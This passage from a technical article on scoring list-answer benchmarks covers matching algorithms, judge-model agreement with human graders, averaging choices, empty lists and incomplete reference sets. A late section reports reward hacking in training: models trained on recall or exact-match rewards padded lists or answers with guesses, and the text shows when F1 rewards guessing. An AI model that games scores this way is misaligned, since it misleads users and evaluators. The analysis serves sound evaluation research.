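Matching must therefore be one-to-one, with each answer and each reference answer in at most one pair. This stops repeated names from inflating recall, but Barça is then unmatched and counts as wrong unless it is first merged with Barcelona. ListQA has no merging step, so a repeated name lowers precision, as it did at TREC. KnowledgeBerg removes only repeats with identical spelling.

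Merging matters for wrong answers too. Suppose the response also names Inter Milan and Internazionale, two names for the same Italian club. Neither name matches anything in the reference set, so the evaluator can't use the reference answers' alias lists to identify them as one mistake instead of two. With Barcelona and Barça merged, precision is 3/5 if the evaluator counts the Italian club twice and 3/4 if it counts the club once. To find such repeats, the evaluator has to compare the response's answers with each other. A list of k answers has k × (k − 1) / 2 pairs, which is 190 for a list of 20, though normalization and alias lists can settle many of them with little computation.

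Merging also goes wrong if a program joins names in a chain. It might match "Inter Miami" with "Inter", and "Inter" with "Inter Milan", then put all three in one group. If one club is a right answer and the other is wrong, the wrong one would no longer be counted separately, and precision would rise. It is safer to merge a group only if every pair in it matches, and to leave an ambiguous name such as "Inter" to a person or a judge model with access to the sentence it came from.

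### Matching as an assignment problem

When every name clearly matches one reference answer or none, one-to-one matching is easy. It becomes harder when an answer resembles several reference answers to different degrees. Mathematicians call this an assignment problem. Let s(i, j) be the similarity between answer i and reference answer j, and let x(i, j) be 1 if the evaluator pairs them and 0 if not. The task is to choose the pairs that maximize:

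total = sum of s(i, j) × x(i, j) over all i and j

under the condition that each answer and each reference answer is in at most one pair.

An obvious shortcut is greedy matching, which takes the most similar pair, sets both of its members aside and repeats. This can fail even with two answers. Suppose the reference set for a question about the side effects of ibuprofen contains "stomach bleeding" and "ulcers", and the extractor has failed to split one of the response's entries. The similarities, invented for illustration, are:

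| Answer in the response | "stomach bleeding" | "ulcers" |
|---|---|---|
| "stomach bleeding and ulcers" | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| "bleeding in the stomach" | 0.85 | 0 |

Greedy matching pairs the first answer with "stomach bleeding" because 0.9 is the highest similarity. This leaves the second answer with "ulcers", where its similarity is 0, so the total is 0.9. The best assignment pairs the first answer with "ulcers" and the second with "stomach bleeding", for a total of 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65. Recall is 1/2 with greedy matching, which finds one of the two reference answers, and 2/2 with the best assignment, which finds both.

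Two lists of ten answers can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways, so trying every assignment is impractical for long lists. Standard algorithms find the best assignment without trying them all, in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the list's length. Matching even a hundred answers takes a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use greedy matching.

The matching with the highest total similarity can still be wrong, because the similarity scores themselves can be misleading. An algorithm that relies on shared words will pair "Inter Milan" with "Inter Miami" if nothing better is available. A separate step must then check whether the paired names refer to the same thing.

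### Two working methods

ListQA uses word overlap to choose the pairs and a judge model to check them:

1. A program computes the word overlap between every item in the response and every reference item. The measure is ROUGE-1, which is in effect the token F1 described above.
2. The Jonker–Volgenant algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total overlap.
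3. For each pair, the judge model sees the question, the reference item and the response's item, and marks the item correct or incorrect. Items without a partner count as incorrect.
4. The program computes precision, recall and F1 as usual, counting only the items marked correct as matches.

The main advantage of this method is that it takes at most ten calls to the judge to compare two lists of ten, while comparing every pair would take 100.

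The judge evaluates only the pairs selected by word overlap, so the method can miss correct answers that are worded differently. In ListQA's published example about South African films, the response wrongly includes *Wonderlus* and omits *Kanarie*. The two titles share no words, so the program leaves them unpaired and the judge never compares them. That is harmless here because they are different films. But "PSG" and "Paris Saint-Germain" share no words either. On the Messi list, the method would pair only Barcelona and Inter Miami with reference answers. Precision and recall would both be 2/4, for an F1 of 0.5 instead of 0.857. Checking alias lists before computing the overlap would fix this.

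For the 14.6% of ListQA questions that ask for a particular order, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also compute a stricter score that pairs items by position. One question, for example, asks for the first four winners of a video game award. A response that names the right four games but swaps the first two gets an ordinary F1 of 1 and an ordered F1 of 0.5. Pairing by position also penalizes omissions heavily. A response that left out the first winner and listed the other three in the right order would score 0, because every game would be in the wrong position. To measure order separately from knowledge, an evaluator could match the items first and then check whether the matched ones are in the right sequence.

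KnowledgeBerg first normalizes the response and reference lists and pairs the items that are then identical. A judge model, Qwen3-30B, receives the remaining response items and the full reference list, and returns true for each item that matches any reference answer and false for the rest. The judge is prompted to accept aliases, translations and small spelling differences, and to answer false if unsure. Finally, a greedy procedure pairs the accepted items with reference answers, using each at most once.

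This needs only one call for a whole list, and the rules settle the easy cases without the judge. But the judge doesn't return which reference answer an item matches, and the pairing step needs that information. Suppose a response lists FC Barcelona, Barça, Paris Saint-Germain and Inter Miami. The rules match all but Barça, and the judge correctly returns true for Barça because it means FC Barcelona. The only unmatched reference answer is the Argentina national team. Nothing in the procedure, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, would stop the program from pairing Barça with Argentina, which would give a perfect score. If the judge returned the number of the matching reference answer, the program could detect the repeat. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may introduce bias, but they don't report a comparison with human verdicts.

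### How accurate and stable ListQA's judge is

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked their method more thoroughly. Human graders marked 3,313 items from the responses of three models to about 200 questions. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the graders on 92.8% of the items (Cohen's kappa = 0.793).

Roughly three quarters of the items were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the graders about three quarters of the time. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Word overlap alone, with a cutoff of 0.5, reached 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.735, only slightly worse than the judge. ListQA's items are mostly names, dates and titles, which models tend to write in the same way as the reference. The judge's advantage would probably be larger on answers with more varied wording.

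The researchers inspected all 3,313 alignments from the pairing step and found 3,303 (99.7%) correct. This figure somewhat overstates the step's accuracy, because a wrong answer usually has no correct match, so its alignment can hardly be a mistake. But even if all ten errors involved correct answers, they would affect only about 1% of the correct answers. Replacing word overlap with a measure of similarity in meaning changed the average score by less than 0.002 for both models tested. Cases such as PSG must therefore be rare in ListQA, though they may be common in other datasets.

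The judge was slightly stricter than the graders for all three models:

| Tested model | Items graded | F1 from human grades | F1 from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 906 | 0.374 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,077 | 0.349 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1,330 | 0.164 | 0.150 |

The judge's F1 was lower than the human graders' F1 in seven of eight topic categories. The exception was lifestyle, where the judge's F1 was 0.003 higher. The largest gap was 0.053, for places of interest. On questions that also asked for details, the judge's average was 0.160, about a seventh lower than the graders' average of 0.185.

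A uniformly strict judge wouldn't affect comparisons between models, but this one lowered the F1 of Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.028 and that of GPT-5.4 by 0.021. The difference of 0.007 is small and may be chance in a sample of this size, but it is about half of the 0.015 gap between the two models on the full benchmark.

The graders also used the same criteria as the judge's prompt, so high agreement shows that the judge applies those criteria much as people do, not that the criteria are right. If the rule against unverifiable details is too strict, both the judge and the graders will be too strict.

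Repeating the judging changed the scores very little. The researchers ran the judge five times on the responses of three models, with some randomness in the judge's output, and no model's average score varied by more than 0.0017. Between 86% and 90% of the questions got the same score in all five runs.

Changing the judge had a larger effect. Three smaller Qwen models rescored all 9,045 responses from Claude Opus 4.6:

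| Judge model | Average F1 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.346 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.362 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.345 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.354 |

On a single question, a Qwen judge's score differed from GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.022 to 0.024 on average. The rank correlations were at least 0.966, so the judges largely agreed on which responses were better. Even the 4-billion-parameter model did well, which weakens the case for classifiers such as PEDANTS. As recently as 2024, Li and colleagues found that open models accepted too many wrong answers.

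Some of this agreement was easy to achieve, since each judge gave nearly 40% of the responses a score of zero. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that smaller judges would produce nearly the same ranking of models, but all the rescored responses came from one model, so the experiment doesn't test this. The gap of 0.016 between two of the judges is about as large as the gap between the benchmark's two best models without extended reasoning, so scores from different judges are not comparable at that level of precision.

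### Judges that did worse

Other researchers have had less success with judge models. *ReCoQA* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on questions about Chinese real estate, such as which apartment complexes are within a certain distance of a school. It used the same judge model as ListQA but had it assess complete answers. The judge sometimes marked a correct list wrong because its order was reversed. For "how many" questions, it accepted responses that listed the items without giving the number.

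The ReCoQA paper concludes that exact match was the most reliable measure for its data. This makes sense because the agents look up most names in the same database that supplied the reference answers, so synonyms are rare. Exact match would be a poor choice for a chatbot that might write "PSG" when the reference answer is "Paris Saint-Germain".

These errors barely show in the judge's total scores. For four models, accuracy according to the judge differed from exact match by at most 0.0031, or about nine questions in a test set of roughly 2,900. The errors partly cancel out because rejecting correct lists lowers the score and accepting lists in place of numbers raises it.

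Ho and colleagues found a different weakness. Their best judge had a correlation of at least 0.77 with human verdicts for names, numbers, places and most other types of answer, but only 0.352 for jobs. Two examples show why:

| Reference answer | Response | Human | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| actor | actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer | wrong | correct |
| professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician | hip hop artist | wrong | correct |

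The judge was more lenient than people when a response contained too many jobs or too few. Only 72 answers, from nine questions, were of this type, so a few unusual questions could account for much of the low correlation. But the examples are list answers graded with a single verdict. Scored as lists, the first response has a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1/1, for an F1 of 0.33. The second has a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/3, for an F1 of 0.5. Both are partly right, so neither "correct" nor "wrong" describes them well.

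### Does judging one item at a time explain the difference?

ListQA's judge compares one pair at a time, which prevents some of these errors. It can't penalize the order of a list because it isn't given the list. The program counts the reference answers that have no match, so it would catch the two missing jobs. Ardestani and colleagues similarly found with LongRecall that checking facts against a few candidates worked much better than putting all the facts in one prompt.

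Judging one item at a time wouldn't help with the "how many" questions, however. The reference there is a single number, so there is only one pair to judge, and the judge would still have to determine that a list of names doesn't answer the question. ListQA avoids this problem because all its questions ask for lists. Judging items separately also wouldn't help with the job answers if the extractor left "actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer" as a single item, because both the response and the reference set must first be split correctly.

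The prompts may also explain part of the difference. ListQA's prompt includes an instruction that order doesn't matter and an example in which "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is marked wrong because the reference is "Malia". Similar instructions might have prevented some of the errors in the other two studies. Ho and colleagues found that their best judge's correlation ranged from 0.85 to 0.91 when they changed the prompt, for example by leaving out the examples or the source text. For Mistral 7B, a much weaker judge, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.80. Strictness can matter even more than accuracy when comparing systems. Chen and colleagues warn that on questions about conversations, a lenient prompt can reverse the ranking of the methods being tested.

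The three studies also measured different things. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report agreement on thousands of items, Ho and colleagues report correlations for each type of answer, and the ReCoQA study describes kinds of error without giving their frequency. ListQA's judge may make the same kinds of error, since 92.8% agreement still leaves about 240 items in disagreement.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran say that judging whole lists agreed poorly with people, but their check on the 3,313 items compares the pairwise judge only with word overlap. A direct test would give one judge the same responses and rules, once as whole lists and once as pairs, and compare both sets of verdicts with human grades. Repeating the test with the lists shuffled would show how much of the difference comes from order.

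## Turning matched sets into a score

After matching, an evaluator has three counts for each question: the number of correct answers in the response (h), the number of distinct answers in the response (s) and the size of the reference set (n). Precision is h/s, recall is h/n, and F1 simplifies to:

F1 = 2h / (s + n)

A benchmark still has to combine these counts over hundreds of questions and decide how to treat empty lists, partly right items and answers in the wrong order. These choices can change a score far more than swapping one good judge model for another.

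### Averaging over questions

Reference sets vary greatly in size. *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who played midfielder for Argentina?", which has 98 correct answers. Suppose a test consists of this question and another with two correct answers. A model gives ten names for the Argentina question, eight of them correct, and finds both answers to the other question.

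| | h | s | n | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Argentina's midfielders | 8 | 10 | 98 | 0.8 | 0.082 | 0.148 |
| Mean of the two questions | – | – | – | 0.9 | 0.541 | 0.574 |
| Pooled counts | 10 | 12 | 100 | 0.833 | 0.1 | 0.179 |

The mean weights every question equally, while pooling weights every answer equally, so the long question almost completely determines the pooled result. The mean is the natural choice if each question stands for one user's request, and most list benchmarks use it. Pooling makes more sense if the aim is to estimate how much of a database a model could fill in.

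"Macro F1" means different things in different papers. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) calls the pooled version micro F1 and the mean over questions per-instance F1, and uses "macro" only for a mean over categories. But many papers on list questions, including the one by Chen and colleagues, use "macro" for the mean over questions.

If a test contains several kinds of question, an evaluator can also average the scores within each kind first, then average the results. LM-KBC, a series of challenges in which language models fill in database entries, averages over subjects and relations (a relation is a type of fact, such as "shares a land border with"). The test set for the 2026 edition, from the workshop AKBC (2026), has 477 rows in six relations, and ten of those rows ask who won an award. Each of the ten has a weight of 1/477 in a plain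 mean but about eight times that, 1/60, if the six relations count equally.

Averaging also explains why some published results look wrong. Chen and colleagues report a precision of 21.33%, a recall of 14.95% and an F1 of 12.24% for Llama-3.1-70B on RoMQA, whose questions have 108 answers on average. For a single response, F1 always lies between precision and recall, but here it is lower than both. The harmonic mean of the reported precision and recall is 17.58%.

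Chen and colleagues computed F1 for each question and then took the mean, so their F1 can correctly be lower than the harmonic mean of their mean precision and mean recall. Suppose one question has ten correct answers and a model gives only one of them. Another question has one correct answer, and the model gives it along with nine wrong ones. F1 is 2/11, or 0.18, on both questions, so mean F1 is also 0.18. But mean precision and mean recall are both 0.55, and so is their harmonic mean. Mean F1 is never higher than the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall, and the two are equal only if the ratio of precision to recall is the same on every question.

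The difference can reverse a ranking, so recomputing F1 from published averages could put the wrong system first. Llatrieval, another system in the same comparison, had a precision of 20.14% and a recall of 15.23%. Their harmonic mean is 17.34%, slightly below the 17.58% for Llama. Yet Llatrieval's mean F1 was 15.53%, more than three points above Llama's.

### Empty lists

Some questions have no correct answers. Mauritius is an island, so the right response to a question about its land borders is an empty list. If the reference set and the response are both empty, the formula for F1 gives 0/0, and the evaluator needs a separate rule. Kalo, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *LM-KBC 2023*, set out these rules:

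| Response | Reference set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one answer | Empty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty | At least one answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The rule in the last row raises the average precision of systems that often return nothing. Suppose a system answers half of the questions with an average precision of 0.5 and returns an empty list for the rest, all of which have valid answers. Its mean precision is 0.75 under this rule, 0.5 if the evaluator leaves the unanswered questions out of the average, and 0.25 if they count as zero.

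The second row makes these questions all or nothing, since a single wrong guess lowers F1 from 1 to 0. It also lets a system score well by never answering. According to *Prompting as Probing* (2022), people in the first LM-KBC dataset had 0.50 places of death on average, because many were still alive. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore get an F1 of about 0.5 on that relation. Kalo and colleagues suggest giving more weight to questions with no answer, because they are the most common kind in many domains (few people hold political office, for example). That would be more realistic, but it would also raise the score of a program that never answers. Separate scores for questions with and without answers would show whether a system scored well only because it returned empty lists.

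With chatbots, an empty list can also have two meanings. The extraction prompt given earlier produces an empty list for both "Mauritius has no land borders" and "I don't know", but only the first is a correct answer. To tell them apart, the extractor needs to record "there are none" as an answer.

### Weighting precision and recall

F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, but a user may care more about one of them. F-beta is a more general measure with an adjustable weight, β:

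F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is F1. A larger β gives more weight to recall, and a smaller one gives more to precision. Suppose a question has ten correct answers. A cautious response gives three answers, all right, and a longer response gives twelve, six of them right.

| Response | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
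| Cautious | 1 | 0.3 | 0.682 | 0.462 | 0.349 |
| Longer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.517 | 0.545 | 0.577 |

The cautious response wins on F0.5 and loses on the other two. For filling a database, even F0.5 may penalize wrong answers too little. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) argues that this task requires high precision, and that scores balancing precision and recall encourage systems with "impractical precision". It focuses instead on results at about 90% precision. To do the same for list questions, an evaluator needs a confidence score for each answer. The evaluator drops the least certain answers until 90% of the rest are right, then reports recall for those that remain.

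**Capped recall.** Few people who ask about Argentina's midfielders want all 98 names. Recall-5 gives full marks for five correct answers, or for all of them if there are fewer than five:

recall-5 = min(h, 5) / min(n, 5)

Gao and colleagues introduced recall-5 in 2023 for QAMPARI, a dataset of list questions built from Wikipedia. *CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) follows their evaluation setup and gives an example from the dataset, which asks for films that John Carpenter both directed and wrote the music for. The reference set has 13 films. A response that names five of them has a recall of 0.38 but a recall-5 of 1.

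The cap has a large effect on long lists. Using recall-5 instead of ordinary recall in F1 raises the score for the ten midfielders from 0.148 to 0.889. The capped score suits someone who wants a few good examples, but it can't test whether a model can produce a complete list, because five correct midfielders give the same recall as all 98.

### Ordered lists and items with several fields

ListQA's scoring by position penalizes omissions heavily. An evaluator who matches the items first can score their order separately by looking at every pair of matched items:

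order score = pairs in the right order / all pairs of matched items

If a response names the right four award winners but swaps the first two, five of the six pairs are in the right order, for an order score of 0.83. If it leaves out the first winner and gives the other three in sequence, the order score is 1 and recall is 3/4, so the omission lowers only recall. The order score is undefined when fewer than two items match.

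Other lists have several fields per item. One ListQA question asks which awards the stunts in *John Wick: Chapter 4* were nominated for, along with the recipient and result for each. The reference answer lists four awards, so it has 12 fields in total. Suppose a response gets everything right except one result, which it gives as "Nominated" instead of "Runner-up". F1 is 3/4 if an item counts only when all its fields are right, and 11/12 if each field counts separately.

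Scoring by field can give credit for very little knowledge. The film itself is the recipient of three of the four awards, and awards have only a few possible results, so a model could guess many of the recipient and result fields. Scoring whole items can give too little credit. A model that gets each field right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets all three right only 51% of the time. Its score would be much lower on questions with three fields than on those with one, even if it knew each fact equally well. A reasonable compromise is to score the fields separately but give credit for a recipient or result only when the award is right.

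### Exact sets and the four outcome classes

The strictest measure, exact-set accuracy, gives a response 1 if it contains every reference answer and nothing else, and 0 otherwise. *CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside F1 for 1,863 questions that require both text and images.

Exact-set accuracy falls quickly as lists get longer. If a model has a 95% chance of including each correct answer and never adds a wrong one, it gets a set of two exactly right 90% of the time but a set of twenty only 36% of the time. Its F1 on the sets of twenty would average about 0.97.

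For DeepSearchQA, Gupta and colleagues sort the responses into four classes and report the results next to F1. One of their examples asks for the planets of the solar system, to which a model might add Pluto. Extended to all four classes, the example looks like this:

| Class | What the response contains | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | every reference answer and nothing else | the eight planets | 1 |
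| Correct with extraneous answers | every reference answer and at least one wrong one | the eight planets and Pluto | 0.941 |
| Partially correct | some reference answers but not all, with or without wrong ones | the planets except Neptune | 0.933 |
| Fully incorrect | no reference answer | Pluto | 0 |

The two middle responses have nearly the same F1, but they take different work to correct. A reader can correct the first by checking the listed names and deleting one. Correcting the second takes another search, and nothing in the list shows that it is incomplete.

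Mean F1 also doesn't show how errors are distributed. A mean of 0.8 could come from a model that is slightly wrong on every question, or from one that is perfect on four questions out of five and entirely wrong on the fifth. In DeepSearchQA's results, GPT-5 with high reasoning had a lower F1 than Gemini 3 Pro (73.2% against 76.9%). Its share of fully correct responses was, if anything, slightly higher, but more of its responses were entirely wrong.

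The classes are coarse, however. "Partially correct" covers both a response that misses one planet and a response that gives one planet and ten moons, so precision and recall are still necessary.

Gupta and colleagues state that F1 is always 1 or 0 on questions with a single answer. For "Who won the 1994 World Cup?", they treat "Brazil and Italy" as a failure because it names both finalists instead of choosing the winner. But the ordinary formula gives this response a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so the evaluator has to program an exception for single-answer questions.

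### What F1 rewards

Without that exception, a model that is uncertain between Brazil and Italy scores higher on average by naming both. If each has a 50% chance of being right, naming one gives an expected F1 of 0.5, while naming both guarantees 0.67.

The same reasoning applies to longer lists. Suppose a response has h correct answers among its s answers, and the model considers adding another that is right with probability p. The expected number of correct answers rises to h + p, and the list grows by one. The addition raises the expected F1 if:

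2(h + p) / (s + 1 + n) > 2h / (s + n)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves:

p > h / (s + n) = F1 / 2

An extra answer therefore raises the expected F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.4, any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right is worth including.

This calculation is exact if h and n are known. A model usually has neither value, so it would have to use its expected F1, which makes the rule approximate. For instance, a guess may be more likely to be right when the reference set is long, which is also when F1 tends to be low.

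Suppose a question has ten correct answers, and a model gives ten answers, four of them right. Its F1 is 0.4. If the model adds ten guesses with a 25% chance each, it can expect 6.5 correct answers among 20, and its expected F1 rises to 0.433. The expected number of wrong answers rises from 6 to 13.5. A reader would probably prefer the shorter list, but the benchmark ranks the longer one higher.

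Lipton and colleagues prove the corresponding result for classifiers, programs that decide whether a label applies to an item. If the program's probabilities are accurate, the best policy is to accept every label whose probability is at least half the highest F1 the program can achieve. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold is never above 50%. The threshold also depends on the other labels' probabilities. In one of their examples, a label with a probability of 10% is worth accepting if it is the most likely in its group, but not if there are many others at 50%. In the second case, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3.

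For list questions, this means that guessing raises a model's score most when the model has the least information about the answers. Lipton and colleagues also show that a program that cannot tell which candidates are right should accept all of them to maximize its expected F1. Suppose a model can tell that four of 20 clubs are correct but not which four. Naming four at random gives an expected F1 of 0.2, and naming all 20 gives 0.33.

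When a question may have no valid answer, a model can score higher by returning an empty list than by guessing. If a person has a 50% chance of being alive, and the model's guess for the place of death would be right 60% of the time if they had died, then under the LM-KBC rules guessing scores 0.3 on average, while an empty list scores 0.5.

F1 does penalize indiscriminate lists. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments on QAMPARI, Llama-3.1-8B read 200 passages separately and listed every possible answer it found. Recall was 69.5%, but precision was only 10.2% and F1 was 16.3%. With all the passages in one prompt, the same model reached an F1 of 28.1%. Checking each candidate from the separate readings and removing the weak ones raised F1 to 36.3%. Listing extra answers therefore raises F1 only if they are reasonably likely to be right.

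### Choosing a rule for the user

Other scoring rules have other thresholds. For measures of the F-beta kind, *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) shows that it is always possible to find an optimal policy that accepts answers above some probability. The same algebra as before gives the break-even point for adding one answer:

p > F-beta / (1 + β²)

At a score of 0.4, the threshold is 8% with F2 and 32% with F0.5, so even F0.5, which favors precision, can reward answers that are more likely wrong than right.

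A direct penalty for wrong answers gives the evaluator more control. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one costs k points, adding an answer pays when:

p > k / (1 + k)

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for nine points. Unlike the F1 threshold, it doesn't fall when the model does badly. Dividing the total by the size of the reference set stops long lists from dominating the average. The result can be negative, which makes it harder to read than a percentage.

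A penalty for wrong answers also rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran list the lack of such a reward among ListQA's limitations. In ListQA, a response with ten answers, all wrong, gets an F1 of 0, and so does an empty response. With a penalty, the empty response would score higher.

Exact-set accuracy also has a threshold of 50% if the answers are independent, because the most likely complete set then contains every answer that is more likely right than wrong. But the incentive to leave out unlikely answers disappears when the model has no chance of completing the set. If it is certain to miss one of the 98 midfielders, adding invented names doesn't lower its score.

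| User's need | Suitable measure | Further answer pays if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| Find every candidate, with a person checking each one | F2 | one fifth of the current score |
| Compare models when missing and wrong answers matter equally | F1 | half the current score |
| Use a list that nobody will check | one point off per wrong answer | 50% |
| Act on a list only if it is complete and correct | exact-set accuracy | 50% |
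| Add facts to a database automatically | nine points off per wrong answer | 90% |

The first row suits a researcher screening studies for a review, because deleting an irrelevant study is easier than finding a missing one. The fourth suits a pharmacist who needs every drug a patient must avoid, since one omission could be dangerous. For a general benchmark, F1 is a reasonable main score if it is reported with precision and recall, so readers can see whether a model raised its score by adding guesses.

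### Set F1 as a training reward

Developers also use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the model can learn to exploit any weakness in them.

Rewarding recall alone leads a model to list far too many items. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to choose software tools for chemistry questions. The questions required 3.15 tool calls on average, but with a reward based only on recall, the model made 18.33 calls per question, half of them repeats. Recall was 98.25% and precision was 19.70%, and in 97% of attempts the model reached its call limit without answering the question. Three rewards based on F1 kept the average within 0.1 of the 3.15 calls required. The experiment scored tool calls rather than factual answers, but the reward counts both in the same way.

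*Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a similar problem with checklists. If the reward is the share of checklist items covered, a response can score high while including a lot of poor material. The paper proposes also measuring the share of the response that is both necessary and factually correct, and using a weighted harmonic mean of the two shares as the reward.

Other researchers have tried to control length more directly:

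- *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) found that rewards for correct lists did not discourage long ones, and proposed reducing the reward as the list grows. This penalizes right and wrong additions equally, so it is a poor fit for questions with many correct answers.
- *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) asks for a fixed number of different answers and rewards the correct ones. The model can't lengthen its list, but if the number is larger than the reference set, it has to fill the remaining places with guesses, as systems could in the first TREC list task.
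- *ZeroSearch* (2025) gave up exact match as a reward because the model wrote very long answers to increase its chance of including the right one. It used an F1 over shared words instead.

The most detailed evidence on set F1 comes from *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search Wikipedia and give several answers when a question allows them. They started with 49,938 questions that had one reference answer each, then used other models to propose alternatives and four judge models to check these against the retrieved text. This added at least one answer to 19% of the questions. If a model gives two names for the same reference answer, they count as two answers but only one hit, so the reward discourages repeats.

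A response in the wrong format earns 0, and a well-formed response with no correct answer earns 0.1. If at least one answer is correct, the reward is:

reward = 1 − α × (1 − F1)

The setting α determines how much an imperfect F1 lowers the reward. Its effect is easiest to see when a question has one reference answer and the model's first guess has a 50% chance of being right. For this case, the third column of the table shows what chance of being right a second guess needs to raise the expected reward.

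| α | Reward for one right answer and one wrong | Second guess pays above | Length of lists in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 21% | close to one answer |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 9% | moderate and stable |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 4% | rose quickly |

With plain F1 as the reward, the threshold would be 25%. All three settings therefore encourage extra answers more than F1 does, yet the model trained with α = 0.8 still ended up giving about one answer per question. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, since more than half of the training questions had a single valid answer. Plain F1 would probably also have produced short lists on these questions. Training on questions with dozens of answers could instead produce long lists, but they didn't test this.

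The researchers chose α = 0.4. The 7-billion-parameter model then gave an average of 1.51 answers per question, though this varied widely between benchmarks. On AmbigQA, it averaged 1.45 answers while the reference sets averaged 2.1, so it was leaving answers out. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, it gave more than one answer to 47% of the questions. When the researchers applied their checking method to other models' responses to MuSiQue, they found valid alternatives for only 19.7% of the questions. The check may have missed some, but many of the extra answers were probably guesses.

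The trained model had an average F1 of 48.4% on four benchmarks, including MuSiQue, compared with 44.4% for a model trained on the same questions with only the original reference answers. These benchmarks have one reference answer per question, so a valid alternative counts as wrong. The higher F1 must come from including the reference answer more often, and recall did rise from 44.4% to 51.2%. The model could be searching better, or it could be adding a second or third guess, which raises F1 when scores are this low.

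## When the reference set is incomplete or disputed

Like the single-answer benchmarks used to test *A²Search*, longer reference sets can omit some correct answers. A model that gives one of these missing reference answers loses precision even though the answer is correct. How often this happens depends largely on how the evaluator built the set.

### Where reference sets lose answers

*QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) takes most of its test questions from the Wikidata database. A query such as "players drafted by the Brooklyn Nets" returns a set of answers, and a program then looks for text to support each one. It collects sentences from the team's Wikipedia page that mention the player, and from the player's page that mention the team. A mention may not support the answer. For example, the page on *The Goonies* names Steven Spielberg several times, but mostly not as a screenwriter.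 A language model therefore decides whether any of the sentences implies the answer. In a manual check, this step removed 70% of the false matches and 7.5% of the correct ones.

The researchers kept a query if at least 80% of its answers passed, and included only the passing answers in the reference set. If Wikidata lists ten players and the program finds support for eight, the other two are dropped even if they are correct. The reference set also lacks any answers that Wikidata never recorded. Paid workers later checked 30,259 answers against Wikipedia and confirmed 96.6% of them, but they saw only the listed answers, so they could not identify missing ones.

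ListQA's annotators wrote each question from a single Wikipedia table, and a second annotator checked the answer against that table. In about 10,000 draft questions, the second annotators flagged missing items 532 times, so people overlook answers even when they have the table in front of them. After corrections, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran audited 481 questions and found errors in eight, or 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.8–3.2%).

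That audit measures how faithfully the reference answers reproduce the tables. If a table of award winners lacks a film, the writer, the second annotator and the auditor all work from the same incomplete table, and the audit finds no error. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge that they didn't check completeness against other sources. They argue that the dates and conditions in each question reduce the risk, and they publish a link to every table so that others can correct the reference sets.

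For DeepSearchQA, three reviewers researched each question without seeing the question writer's answer. If the results differed, the team corrected the answer, rejected the reviewer's version or dropped the question as ambiguous. This process can find answers that the writer's sources lack, which a check against one table can't do. If the writer and the reviewers each had a 50% chance of finding an obscure answer and searched independently, all four would miss it about 6% of the time. The real risk is probably higher because their searches aren't independent: people use the same search engines and read the same top results.

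KnowledgeBerg asks for closed lists, whose members an authority has fixed. Its 1,183 list questions have between 5 and 161 answers each. It is easy to check whether an answer is complete against such a list, but the list depends on the authority. One anatomy textbook may list the duodenum as a separate part of the digestive tract, while another includes it in the small intestine. Authorities also revise their lists, as the International Astronomical Union did in 2006 when it stopped counting Pluto as a planet.

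*CMASS* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, has explicit rules for accepting a reference set as complete. Either a document must give the full list or its size, or someone must check every member of a fixed domain, such as the countries of Europe for the question of which countries the Danube flows through. If neither is possible, a recorded search must find no further answers and leave no plausible candidate unresolved. To exclude a candidate, an evaluator needs a fact that shows which condition it fails; finding nothing about the candidate isn't enough.

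### How many answers are missing

Amouyal and colleagues checked the reference sets of their own dataset, QAMPARI, on 200 randomly chosen questions, which they call ExtendedSet. One of them spent 12 minutes on each question looking for further correct answers. This added an average of 3.13 answers per question (median 2, maximum 16), though 30% of the questions gained none. QAMPARI's test questions have about 13 reference answers on average, so roughly one in five of the correct answers now known had been missing. The real share is higher, because 12 minutes is too short to complete a long list.

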